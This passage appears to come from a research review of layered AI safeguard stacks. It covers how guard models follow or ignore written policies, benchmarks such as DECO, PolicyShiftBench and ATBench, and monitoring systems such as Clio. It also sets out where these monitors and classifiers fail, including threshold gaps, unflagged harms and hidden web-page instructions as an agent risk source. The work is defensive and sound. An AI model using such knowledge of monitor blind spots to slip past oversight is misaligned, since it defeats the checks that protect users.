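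Some taxonomies already include dependence on chatbots. WildGuardMix, from 2024, has a category for mental health and over-reliance crises, and LEG achieved an F1 of 94 on it. According to *KSAFE-MM*, earlier benchmarks left out or only partly covered the related risk of anthropomorphism, where people treat a system as a person. A stack with definitions like those in WildGuardMix lists dependence but hardly tests for it, because it uses single prompts. A prompt such as "I can't cope without you" may be easy to catch, but the lost sleep and neglected schoolwork may never appear in a prompt. If a stack's taxonomy has no category for dependence, the harm is a gap in its coverage.

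The borderline political topics in *STAR-1* are a different case, because the developers considered them and decided not to train on them. Someone who thinks one of those topics is harmful disagrees with that decision, and a better search for omissions would not resolve the disagreement.

Computer-use agents operate a computer through its ordinary programs. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a system that finds new risks from these agents and uses them to train a guard. The system starts with a set of keywords and searches for papers, reports and system analyses published before a cutoff date. It builds a taxonomy of threats from these sources, and repeats the search with new keywords until it has found enough new entries or the keywords stop leading to anything new. It then turns the threats into tasks that an agent can carry out, records what the agent does, labels each recording as safe or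 unsafe with reasons, and trains the guard on the results.

The search automates a lot of work that people would otherwise do by hand, but it can find only threats that someone has already described in public. If attackers discover a method in January and researchers publish it in June, the search cannot find it before June. It would also have trouble finding a harm that people describe only in complaints to a company or private conversations.

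Companies could shorten this wait by looking for new harms themselves before they release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. It gave one company's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks, because the document described no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. The company promised red teaming by human experts, but not explicitly for that purpose. The grade covers only the document, and the company may do more in practice.

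The same evaluation also quotes a framework that reserves a company's closest attention for severe harms that people either feel immediately or cannot remedy. A dependence that grows over a year would often not meet these criteria, although another of the company's policies might cover it.

### Updating the layers

Once a developer has written a new category, the layers start using it at different times. A policy-conditioned guard is the quickest to change. Operators can add a category to the guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* at the time of use, so the guard could start checking for the new harm the same day if it follows the new text. A classifier with a fixed definition first needs new examples, labels and training. The main model usually takes longest. Islam and Surdeanu point out that teaching it about a new safety concern means retraining it, which is expensive.

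Retraining a guard can also make it worse at detecting some harms. On Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth, while its scores for several rarer harms rose. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem using 32,460 human-labelled examples in 15 categories of harm. Different threats need different boundaries between safe and unsafe, and a single guard has difficulty learning them all at once. The paper's alternative, RouteGuard, is modular, so a developer can extend it to cover a new threat. With a single guard, the developer has to retest all the old categories after adding a new one, which further delays coverage of the new harm.

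Any layer can block a request, however, so updating one layer helps even before the slower ones are updated. In the earlier example, about 86% of uncovered harm got past three layers. If the developer updates one layer to catch 95% of this harm, the share that gets through falls to 4.5%. Updating a second layer in the same way reduces it to about 0.2%. A developer who cannot update every layer at once should therefore start with the one that is quickest to change.

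That first layer needs access to evidence of the harm. Adding "working out a private person's movements" to the policy of a guard that reads prompts would probably help with the man's request, since his prompt contains both the posts and the question. Adding "emotional dependence" to the same policy would help much less with a teenager who has stopped sleeping. The developer would have to add that category to usage monitoring, which can follow an account over several weeks. Even then, the developer would know about the lost sleep only if the teenager mentioned it or kept writing at three in the morning.

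## Whether a guard follows a different policy when given one

An operator can add a category to a policy-conditioned guard in minutes, but the new category offers no protection unless the guard follows the new text. Similarly, a developer who wants specification diversity from a single guard can run it several times with different policies, but this gives different layers only if the policies lead to different verdicts.

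### From policy text to verdict

A policy-conditioned guard compares content with a supplied policy and returns a verdict. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, shows two ways of arranging the input. DynaGuard-8B receives a numbered list of rules and a transcript, and outputs a single PASS or FAIL for the whole list. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in the developer message and the conversation in the user message. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as two open-weight reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

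This design makes specifications easy to vary. A developer can download one guard, give it a different policy at each layer, and change any policy by editing a few sentences.

A developer can save more computation by putting several policies into one prompt. *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with the detailed MLCommons policies in a single block. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives its guard a numbered list of policies and instructs it to judge the text against each one independently. If a guard applied each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time. A single verdict for the whole list would hide many of these errors, since a guard can reach the right verdict by applying the wrong rule.

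A guard may also reach the right answer without using the policy. It has learned from its training what people usually consider harmful, so it might block a request for bomb-making instructions whether or not the policy mentions bombs. A test that uses only one policy cannot show whether the guard followed the policy or relied on its training.

### Changing the policy and keeping the content

A tester can find out whether the written policy shapes a guard's effective specification by keeping the content fixed, changing the policy, and checking whether the answer changes when, and only when, the new policy requires it. For the man's request for a timetable of his former partner's evenings, the test could look like this.

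| Change to the policy | Correct response | What a wrong response means |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule against working out a private person's movements | Change from safe to unsafe | The guard lets through a harm that the policy now covers |
| Remove the only rule that prohibits the request | Change from unsafe to safe | The guard blocks something the policy now allows |
| Put the same rules in a different order | No change | The verdict depends on something irrelevant |

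The first two changes test opposite abilities. A guard that blocks everything always blocks a newly prohibited request but fails every removal test, and a guard that allows everything does the reverse. A tester therefore needs to report the two results separately, or count a success only when the guard gives the right answer both before and after the change.

### Three criteria for the same text

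Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, ran a test of this kind on four general-purpose models. They used texts from four moderation datasets and asked each model to judge every text under three criteria, one at a time.

Under the appearance criterion, a text is unsafe if explicit or severe language dominates it. Under the intention criterion, it is unsafe if the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Under the demonstration criterion, it is unsafe only if it contains practical instructions or details that someone could imitate. A user who asks how to kill someone and get away with it shows harmful intent but provides no instructions. The question is therefore unsafe under the intention criterion and safe under the demonstration criterion, but Llama-3.1-70B labelled it unsafe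 under both.

The existing datasets had no separate labels for the three criteria. Zhang and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4.1, score each text from 0 to 10 on six qualities, such as offensive vocabulary, support for the act described and step-by-step guidance. They did not give GPT-4.1 the criteria, and used fixed formulas to turn its scores into labels. They call the system of six scores DECO, for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content.

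They measured recall, the share of unsafe texts that a model caught under each criterion. When they applied two criteria to one text, they also measured pair accuracy, which counts a pair of answers as correct only if both are right. Same-label pair accuracy covers texts that should get the same label under both criteria, and different-label pair accuracy covers the rest. The table gives simple averages of the published results over the four datasets, with pair accuracy for the intention and demonstration criteria.

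| Model | Recall, appearance | Recall, intention | Recall, demonstration | Same-label pairs correct | Different-label pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 38% | 36% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 59% | 57% | 85% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88% | 71% | 81% | 80% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 73% | 77% | 67% | 25% |

All four models caught most texts with severe language. Their recall on the other two criteria varied widely between datasets, from 16% to 90% for intention and from 20% to 99% for demonstration. The larger problem is that three of the four models did about as well on the pairs in the last column as guessing each answer at random, which would get 25% right. The high scores on same-label pairs are less reassuring than they look, because a model can score well by approving nearly everything when most texts in a dataset are safe under both criteria.

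When the appearance and demonstration criteria called for different labels, GPT-5.2 got 76% of pairs right on average and Gemini got 69%, so both models responded to the wording of the criteria to some extent. They had more difficulty separating two criteria that both concern the meaning of a text.

Because the labels come from GPT-4.1's scores, some of the models' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors. Five people checked 200 examples, chosen to include many texts with different labels. Where a majority agreed, their decision matched the label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. The sample is small for a study of this size, but if the labels are that accurate in general, labelling errors would explain only a small part of a score near 25%. The results also held when the researchers made the formulas stricter or more lenient.

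The effect on a safeguard stack depends on which error a model makes. If it labels the question about killing unsafe under both criteria, the stack blocks the question, which is what most developers would want. If it labels a text safe under both criteria when one prohibits it, two layers built on those criteria both miss the text. On Civil Comments, a collection of public comments, most errors under the intention and demonstration criteria were misses. On ToxicChat, three of the four models made more false alarms.

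### One image under several policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that judge images. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts each, for 2,000 cases in total. The policies imitate those of actual services. For instance, a poster with a web address passes a basic policy on hate speech and profanity but breaks an anti-spam policy that prohibits links. For all but three of the images, the guard should block the image in some cases and allow it in others.

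Their labels are better supported than the DECO labels. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon or a licence plate, and a written rule for each policy turned the majority answers into a label. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with them about 89% of the time.

Song and colleagues measure how sensitive a guard is to the policy with a Policy Shift Score. They group cases that share an image and a risk category, then form every pair within each group in which one policy permits the image and another prohibits it. A pair is correct only if the guard gives the right answer under both policies. The score is the percentage of correct pairs in each group, averaged over all groups. A guard that decided from the image alone would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 25.

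GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, had a Policy Shift Score of 3.2, which means that it almost never gave the two different answers that a pair required. It also recognised violations poorly. Its accuracy was only 52.2%, and its average F1 of 59.2 was lower than the F1 of about 67 that a guard would get by blocking every image.

Other models did much better. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained for this task, scored 72.1, up from 4.8 for the model they started from. Guards of this kind therefore don't always score low, and a result for one guard may not apply to another.

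### Removing only the violated rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested text guards more precisely in *LPG*. They used DynaBench, a set of conversations that each come with a list of rules, about 14 on average and as many as 91. For each conversation that broke one or more rules, they deleted only those rules, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in 36%.

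Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how closely it attends to the rules. Its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9, so it may have called many of these conversations safe even before the researchers removed anything. If the published rate includes those conversations, part of the 64% reflects missed violations. This problem can't explain DynaGuard's low rate, because excluding such conversations would lower it further.

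In a second condition, Li and colleagues removed the entire policy. F1 then fell below 6 for all three models, from 55.1 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning and 56.6 for DynaGuard, because they labeled nearly everything safe. This is strong evidence that the models depend on the policy text in some way, since a guard that applied only a general standard of harm would have kept catching violations.

The two results are compatible if DynaGuard responds more reliably to the presence of a list of rules than to what the rules say. With no rules, a conversation has nothing to violate, so "safe" is an easy answer. If a dozen rules remain, a suspicious conversation may still seem to break one of them, and that judgement could sometimes be reasonable. For example, if the developer deletes the rule against working out someone's movements but keeps one against harassment, a guard could defensibly block the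 man's request as harassment. The test counts every such verdict as a mistake, so it depends on the dataset having identified every rule that each conversation breaks.

The order of the rules also mattered. When Li and colleagues reversed or shuffled the list on another dataset, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning kept about the same accuracy, though some of its individual verdicts changed. Two DynaGuard layers given the same rules in different orders would therefore sometimes disagree. Using both could catch a few extra cases, but they would still look for the same harms.

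### Learning to follow unfamiliar policies

One remedy for guards that follow policies poorly is to train them on more policies. Results so far suggest that this helps most with policies similar to those in the training data. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in several formats, such as conversations and records of an AI agent's actions. They then added material generated from the training policies of PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether an agent has broken a given policy.

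After the extra training, the guard's F1 on PolicyGuardBench's own test rose from 64.8 to 70.3. On DynaBench, whose policies come from a different source, it rose only from 74.9 to 75.3, and on a benchmark of agent behaviour without supplied policies it stayed at about 66.5. The small gain on DynaBench could mean that the guard had already learned most of what that test requires, since its score before the extra training was close to DynaGuard-4B's 75.5. But F1 does not measure whether either guard changed its verdicts for the right reason.

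Image guards show a similar problem. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same images under five policies, ranging from one that permits everything to one that prohibits even a picture of a couple embracing. They found that guards trained under a single policy overfitted to it, so they developed SafeGuard-VL to adapt to different policies. When Song and colleagues tested a version of SafeGuard-VL on PolicyShiftBench, its Policy Shift Score was only 4.0.

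The kind of training matters as well as the number of policies. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched prompts in which the same image is acceptable under one policy and prohibited under another, teaching it to give a higher "unsafe" score under the prohibiting policy. When the larger model trained on the same kind of prompts without this comparison, its average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. *SingGuard* also varies the policy and changes the label to match. Such pairs make it hard for a guard to learn to judge content while ignoring the policy.

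Even this training did not prepare PolicyShiftGuard-7B for every new policy. Its accuracy on privacy cases was 90.6% under the kinds of policy it had trained on, but 15.3% under privacy policies held out of training. One of the benchmark's privacy policies may explain the drop. It reverses the usual logic by blocking every image that does not show an identity document or bank card, as an identity-verification service might. Nearly all the held-out privacy cases seem to call for a block, since a model that passed almost everything got none of them right. PolicyShiftGuard-7B therefore probably let through about 85% of the images it should have blocked. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, got 92% of the same cases right.

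### Deleted rules and new rules

DynaGuard did poorly when rules were deleted, but a developer who has just discovered a harm needs the guard to apply an added rule. Failing to drop an old rule has different consequences from failing to apply a new one. A guard that keeps enforcing a deleted rule frustrates users and makes the product harder to adapt, but in a safeguard stack it can also be useful, because it still stops a harm that its policy no longer lists. Similarly, the guards whose training data had been stripped of fraud and violence still recognised both.

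If a guard fails to apply a new rule, the specification gap stays open even though the policy appears to close it. This is the more serious fault for new harms, and the rule-removal experiment did not measure it. That experiment tested whether a guard would stop blocking something it may have recognised as harmful from its training, whereas a new harm requires the guard to start blocking something it used to allow.

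The three models in the removal experiment caught far more violations with a policy than without one, so written rules can make a guard block things it would otherwise pass. However, the experiment compared a full list of rules with no list, and DynaGuard had trained on rules from the same source. PolicyShiftGuard's privacy results show that a guard can follow familiar policies well and still mostly fail to apply an unusual one. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 20% of the texts that met the demonstration criterion, even with that criterion in its prompt.

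A developer can measure the fault by collecting examples of the new harm that the guard currently allows, adding the rule, and counting how many verdicts change. The test also needs similar but harmless requests. A rule against working out a private person's movements should change the verdict on the man's request, but not on the request from the woman who pastes in her own posts to see how much she has revealed.

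This matters most for a stack whose layers are all one model with different prompts. In the earlier example, updating one of three layers to catch 95% of uncovered harm, instead of 5%, cut the share that got through from 86% to 4.5%. If the updated layer applies the new rule in only a third of cases and behaves as before in the rest, it misses 65% of that harm, and about 59% gets past the whole stack.

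Giving all three layers the new rule might not help much more. If their failures to apply it were independent, about 27% of the harm would get through. But copies of one model are likely to fail in the same cases, and if all three always gave the same verdict, the figure would remain at 65%. Adding the rule to a second, different model would give the developer a better chance of blocking more harm, provided that model follows it.

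Giving one guard several policies can still be worthwhile, because policies are easy to add and some models do change their verdicts when the policy changes. Before counting the policies as separate protections, the developer should run the same harmful requests under each one and measure how often the guard blocks a request under one policy but not another. If the verdicts hardly ever differ on requests that the policies treat differently, the stack in effect has only one specification.

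## Ways to give the layers different things to catch

Running one guard under several policies achieves little if all the policies come from one list of harms. To get specifications that really differ, a developer can change who writes the list, change the kind of test a layer applies, or do without a list of harms. The six methods below miss different harms, and some block far more harmless use than others.

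### Lists that separate teams write from different sources

The simplest method is to give each layer its own harm taxonomy, written by a team that hasn't seen the other taxonomies and works from different material. One team might start from the law, another from records of past incidents, and another from the people AI systems have affected. Each layer still decides by checking whether a text fits one of its categories.

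These sources draw attention to different harms. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) sorts 575,000 social media posts from 18 months into a taxonomy of AI harms. About 82,000 posts concern psychological distress, and about 78,000 concern how platforms are run, including excessive moderation and the lack of a remedy for wrong decisions. Only about 14,000 concern cybersecurity, the subject on which company policies agreed most in 2024. The counts reflect what people choose to post about, and victims of cyberattacks may never learn that AI played a part. But a team that started from these posts would be unlikely to overlook psychological distress and would probably count wrongful blocking as a harm.

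A specification based on professional records can include harms that neither lawyers nor users would think of. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a taxonomy of 21 risks for AI systems that act as clinicians. Its developers combined five existing patient-safety frameworks, including one from the World Health Organization, and refined the result with a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their views over several rounds until they largely agree. Many of the risks concern what patients tell the system, from leaving something out by accident to making it up. A patient who forgets to mention a blood thinner hasn't asked for anything prohibited, so a list of prohibited content wouldn't cover this danger.

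Incident records are more limited, because they contain only what someone has already noticed. Anthropic (2026), for example, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A taxonomy based on those accounts would describe real attacks in detail but leave out any kind of misuse that Anthropic had not recognised.

Separate lists can also share a gap. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examined 17 published safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks. Of the 144 categories defined clearly enough to classify reliably, none covered harm that another person does to a child, so none was made for a child who tells a chatbot about abuse at home. A category that could not be classified might cover this case, but the result is still a reason not to rely on the number of lists.

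Each new list also adds some wrongful refusals. A list from fraud lawyers might prohibit impersonation so broadly that the system refuses to help a novelist write a letter in a character's name.

### Criteria of different kinds

A developer can also have each layer judge the same request by a different criterion. One layer might check the topic, another the user's intent, another whether the answer contains details someone could act on, and another the likely consequences.

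Existing taxonomies focus mostly on the model's output. Of the 144 categories that Egal and Taskin classified, 104 describe properties of the output, 25 describe the user's intent, and only 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. A layer that evaluated how an answer would affect people would therefore differ from most current guards.

The criteria give different results for the man who wants a timetable of his former partner's evenings. His request is about exercise and travel, and he gives no reason for it, so layers that check topic or intent have little to go on. But the timetable contains places and times that someone could act on, and one foreseeable consequence is that he waits for her outside the gym. If he had written only that he would get back at her for leaving him, the message would contain no usable detail, but a layer that checks intent could catch it.

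Consequences are the hardest criterion to apply because they often depend on facts outside the text. This criterion is also the most likely to be applied too broadly, since almost any answer, even a bus timetable, could contribute to some harm. The developer therefore has to specify how likely and how serious a consequence must be before the layer flags an answer. A criterion about usable detail can also be too broad, because repair manuals and chemistry lessons contain such detail. The models also have to keep the criteria separate, which those tested by Zhang and colleagues often failed to do.

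A layer can also recognise the harm in a child's report of abuse but respond to it wrongly. A topic filter may react to the description of abuse and suppress the conversation, but Egal and Taskin argue that such a disclosure needs a different response. Adding more layers that can only block makes a refusal more likely. At least one layer has to be able to direct the conversation to a supportive answer or a trained person, and its decision has to override the filter's.

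### A list of permitted uses

A layer with a list of permitted uses refuses any request that doesn't match a use on the list, or sends it to a reviewer. It can therefore stop harms that nobody foresaw, but it also stops unforeseen harmless requests.

How many harmless requests an allowlist stops depends on the product. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that Anthropic uses to analyse how people use its Claude models. In a million conversations, they found thousands of different tasks, including interpreting dreams, running a fantasy role-playing game and modelling traffic flow. The largest broad category, web and mobile development, made up only a little over 10% of the total. Nobody could list all these tasks in advance, so the developer of a general chatbot would have to either refuse a lot of ordinary use or include entries as broad as "help with writing",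 which would let almost anything through.

A library or a bank could write a much shorter list for its chatbot. Even then, the people it turns away may be the ones who most need help. If the list covers only living customers' accounts, a widow who asks how to close her late husband's account will be refused. Referring her to staff costs more but treats her better.

This method misses any harm that looks like a permitted use. For example, if the list of permitted uses includes "summarise text that the user provides", the man who provides forty posts will get the timetable he asks for.

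### Unusual use and clusters of traffic

A layer can also search for patterns in traffic without a list of harms. In Clio, a model first summarises each conversation. The system converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups conversations with similar embeddings. A model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy for analysts to explore. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

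In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's usage policy on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. The policy prohibits coordinated abuse, but a layer that reads one conversation at a time could not apply that rule.

Illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers without permission, may be similar, since each question can look ordinary even though the volume and pattern of questions reveal the activity. It was among the seven areas of harm in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

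Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers, which often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its scores and the classifiers' flags disagreed. This is useful, but it depends on what the scoring model treats as harmful. Clustering can reveal a group of conversations, but a person or model still has to judge whether the group is harmful.

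*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a newer system at the security company Sangfor that looks for harms its guard has never learned. Such requests tend to have ordinary wording, so filters that look for strange text miss them. The system instead scores each conversation's novelty using its ten nearest neighbours among the embeddings, to find meanings far from the guard's training data. It groups the most unusual conversations and sends each group to human reviewers once the group has at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. If it is a new harm, the conversations become the starting point for new training examples.

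The threshold of 30 saves reviewers from reading every unusual request, but a harm that only five people attempt will never reach them. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding single cases of extreme misuse and cannot determine what a user intends. A harmful request can also have the same meaning as thousands of harmless ones, in which case it isn't unusual.

Neither system has to block much harmless use, because people review the clusters before anyone acts on them, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. The larger drawback is reduced privacy. In ordinary use, Clio discards small clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of clusters with fewer than 50 chats. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and a small number of staff can trace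 results to individual accounts.

### Rules on an agent's actions and their effects

When an AI system can act as well as talk, a layer can check what it does. The specification might require the agent to get confirmation before spending money, or forbid it to send customer files outside the company. The layer checks which tools the agent calls, the values it gives them and the results, so it can stop a theft even if every message sounds innocent.

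*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework that could help developers write such rules. The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents using tools, of which 497 are unsafe. Each unsafe record has one label on each of three dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where did the danger come from? | 8 | A malicious user; hidden instructions on a web page; corrupted results from a tool |
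| Failure mode | What did the agent do wrong? | 14 | Acting without confirmation; trusting a tool's results unchecked; skipping a required step |
| Real-world harm | What damage resulted? | 10 | Loss of privacy; financial loss; disruption of a public service |

Li, Luo and colleagues use the dimensions to generate varied test cases and diagnose failures, but a developer could also base a separate layer on each one. A rule about a failure mode, such as requiring confirmation before any payment, can stop a new kind of scam before anyone has described it. A rule about damage, such as a daily limit on how much money can leave an account, works even when the agent fails in an unfamiliar way.

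Guards built around lists of harmful content did badly on these records. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of the unsafe ones, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.8% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 30.9%. AgentDoG, a guard trained on records of agents' actions, flagged 88.9%. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of a different specification, because Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are prompted to judge only the last message, and AgentDoG's developers use the same three dimensions as the benchmark.

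AgentDoG's published precision implies that it also flagged about 60% of the safe records. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe records and flagged about 40% of the safe ones, while Gemini 3 Flash caught 71% and flagged about 18%. In many of the safe records, the agent meets a danger and handles it correctly, so false alarms would probably be rarer in everyday traffic. Still, a company could hardly let AgentDoG block actions if its false alarm rate were anywhere near 60%. A fixed limit in ordinary software, such as a maximum refund, is more predictable than a model's judgement of a whole record.

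Rules on actions do little about harm that an agent causes through words alone. Effects on people's feelings are also hard for models to identify. None of the four models that Li, Luo and colleagues compared by category correctly labelled psychological harm in more than 16% of the relevant records. The benchmark uses finished records, but a protective layer has to decide before the agent acts, when less of the record is available.

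### Human review and incident reporting with an open brief

A company can ask human reviewers to report anything that might hurt someone, whether or not a rule covers it. Reviewers can use ordinary moral judgement and ask questions, but they can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic, so the company needs a way to choose which cases they see.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes one way that Anthropic does this. A model summarises each interaction, then typically combines the summaries for one user into a report. Its instructions list potential harms but also tell it to flag other obviously harmful use. Reviewers then check the interactions that the report cites. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the list did not explicitly cover such attempts. This is only modest evidence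 that the system can find new harms, since most language models would recognise the danger of explosives. The attempts may also have come from Anthropic's own testers, because the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues report from other users was advertising spam.

Some harms become known only because users complain. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes how a chatbot for people with eating disorders was suspended after users reported that it kept recommending weight loss, calorie restriction and frequent weighing. The same advice might be acceptable on a fitness website, but the users could see the problem because they knew the chatbot was advising people with eating disorders.

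Companies can also learn from outsiders. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic's investigators find leads through intelligence partners and public sources, as well as detection tools and enforcement staff. Their findings can then change the automatic layers. After discovering one cybercrime operation, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and introduced a new detection method.

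A complaint form can undo the benefit of an open brief if it makes people choose from a fixed menu, because the menu is a taxonomy. Even a good form won't help victims who don't know what has happened to them. This method blocks little legitimate use, apart from mistaken account closures. However, it requires strangers to read private conversations, and the first victims are harmed before anyone responds.

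### One request to an energy supplier

Suppose an energy supplier's customer-service assistant can look up smart-meter readings, which show a home's electricity use every half hour. A man asks for the past month's readings, saying the bill looks high. He passes the identity check because his name is still on a joint account. But he moved out in spring, and the readings will show him when his former partner gets up, goes out and comes home.

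The supplier's taxonomy covers threats, fraud and giving customer data to people who are not account holders. It has no entry for using a joint account to watch someone, so every layer that uses the taxonomy lets the request through.

Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask for half-hourly readings. Two hundred of them no longer live at the address, and ten of those are watching a former partner. The table shows what each method might do if the supplier added it to the stack.

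| Method | What the new layer does | Harmful requests stopped (of 10) | Harmless requests stopped (of 9,990) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate list | Checks the conversation against a list from a domestic abuse charity, which includes monitoring through shared accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Different criterion | Asks whether the answer would reveal when someone is at home | 10 | 9,990 |
| Permitted uses | Finds "meter readings for account holders" on the list | 0 | 0 |
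| Clustering | Groups the ten requests with thousands of others like them | 0 | 0 |
| Rule on actions | Checks that the customer lives at the address before releasing detailed readings | 10 | 190 |
| Human review | Waits for a complaint | 0 at first | 0 |

The charity's list describes exactly this harm, but the guard reads only the conversation, which doesn't show that the man has moved out. If the guard could also read the account record, it might do as well as the rule on actions.

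The criterion about consequences is correct in every case, but it is useless as a reason to block a request because the readings of any occupied home reveal when people are in. The rule on actions works better because it uses a fact about the customer. The 190 harmless requests it stops might come from landlords who pay their tenants' bills or people who look after a parent's account. The supplier could inconvenience these customers less by giving them daily totals, which are enough to check most bills, and releasing the detailed readings only if the resident agrees.

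The supplier could have derived this rule from the general principle that people should get only the data they need for their purpose, without thinking of abusive former partners. *ATBench* has a failure mode for agents that use more access than they should. Without a general principle of this kind, the supplier might not think of the rule until it saw the charity's list or one of the women complained.

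A different harm would change the results. If a gang used a hundred accounts to claim small refunds for power cuts that never happened, every claim might satisfy the rules on actions, but clustering would have a good chance of finding the gang, especially if the claims used similar wording.

### Writing the second specification for the first one's weak points

Since each method misses something, a developer should choose the second specification based on where the first is weakest. This is forced diversity applied to specifications. Asking for "a different taxonomy" is too vague, because another team may produce the same categories under new names.

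Evidence of weak points could come from complaints that fit no category, examples that labellers disagreed on, and cases that a previous filter put under "Other". The developer then looks for what these cases have in common. If many of them depend on events over several weeks, the second specification should cover patterns in an account's use. If they depend on who the user is, it should include checks against reliable records. A specification based on a common cause can also catch harms nobody has reported yet, whereas a list of the individual cases would cover only those cases. The second specification can leave out whatever the first already handles well, which keeps it short and limits the number of harmless requests it blocks.

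A mathematical result from City University London supports forcing diversity when developers are unsure which method is better. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) consider a system of two programs that works as long as either program works. Developers can use method A or method B. Suppose A has a 5% chance of producing a program that is too unreliable and B has a 50% chance, but nobody knows this at the start.

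In the worst case, two unreliable programs always fail together, so the system is too unreliable whenever both programs are. If the project requires one program from each method, the chance that both are too unreliable is 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. If each team chooses freely and picks the better method 70% of the time, each program has an 18.5% chance of being too unreliable, and the chance that both are is 3.4%. Free choice gives a lower chance than the requirement only if teams pick the better method more than about 76% of the time.

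The general formula uses k, the chance that A produces an unreliable program divided by the chance that B does. Forced diversity gives the better worst case unless teams choose A with probability above 1/(1 + √k). When k is 0.1, as in this example, that threshold is 0.76. If teams are equally likely to choose either method, forcing diversity never makes the worst case worse, however much the methods differ.

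The result requires the two developments to be independent, meaning that a bad outcome in one doesn't change the probability of a bad outcome in the other. Popov and colleagues think this is believable only for a given set of high-level requirements, which they note may be incorrect. Two teams that follow the same faulty taxonomy could therefore meet the condition and still miss the same harm. To get the benefit for specifications, the developer has to have each team write its own taxonomy independently. The result also applies only to stacks in which any layer can block, not to those in which layers vote, and it doesn't account for false alarms.

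Popov and colleagues illustrate their argument with 246 programs for a mathematical problem, 217 in C and 29 in Pascal. Among pairs formed without regard to language, 2.3% had at least one failure in common, compared with 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language. The mixed pairs did better because fewer of the Pascal programs had faults. When both programs were faulty, only 24% of the mixed pairs had no failures in common, compared with 40% of pairs formed without regard to language, but this comparison includes only three faulty Pascal programs. Forcing diversity reduced the risk of relying on two programs from the worse group, but it did not make the failures more different. Popov and colleagues say that existing models cannot predict how far a project's benefit will exceed the worst case.

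### Objections to using several specifications

One objection is that the policies may contradict each other. Blocking the request settles most conflicts, but sometimes refusing is also wrong. The man may have a legal right to data about an account in his name, while a policy on abuse requires the supplier to withhold it. A developer needs to decide in advance which policy takes priority in such cases and which cases need a human decision. There is often a less drastic response than refusal, such as providing the daily totals.

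Critics could also object that users won't know which rule they have broken. When a layer has written rules, the developer can record which one caused the refusal and show it to the user. Clustering and novelty scores don't identify a rule, which is a good reason to use them only to select cases for review. A full explanation can also be dangerous, because a man who learns that the supplier suspects him of watching his former partner may blame her. He can still get a general explanation and a way to appeal, but the objection partly holds in such cases. The tens of thousands of complaints in *Move Fast and Mend Things* about moderation and the lack of remedies suggest that many users would share it.

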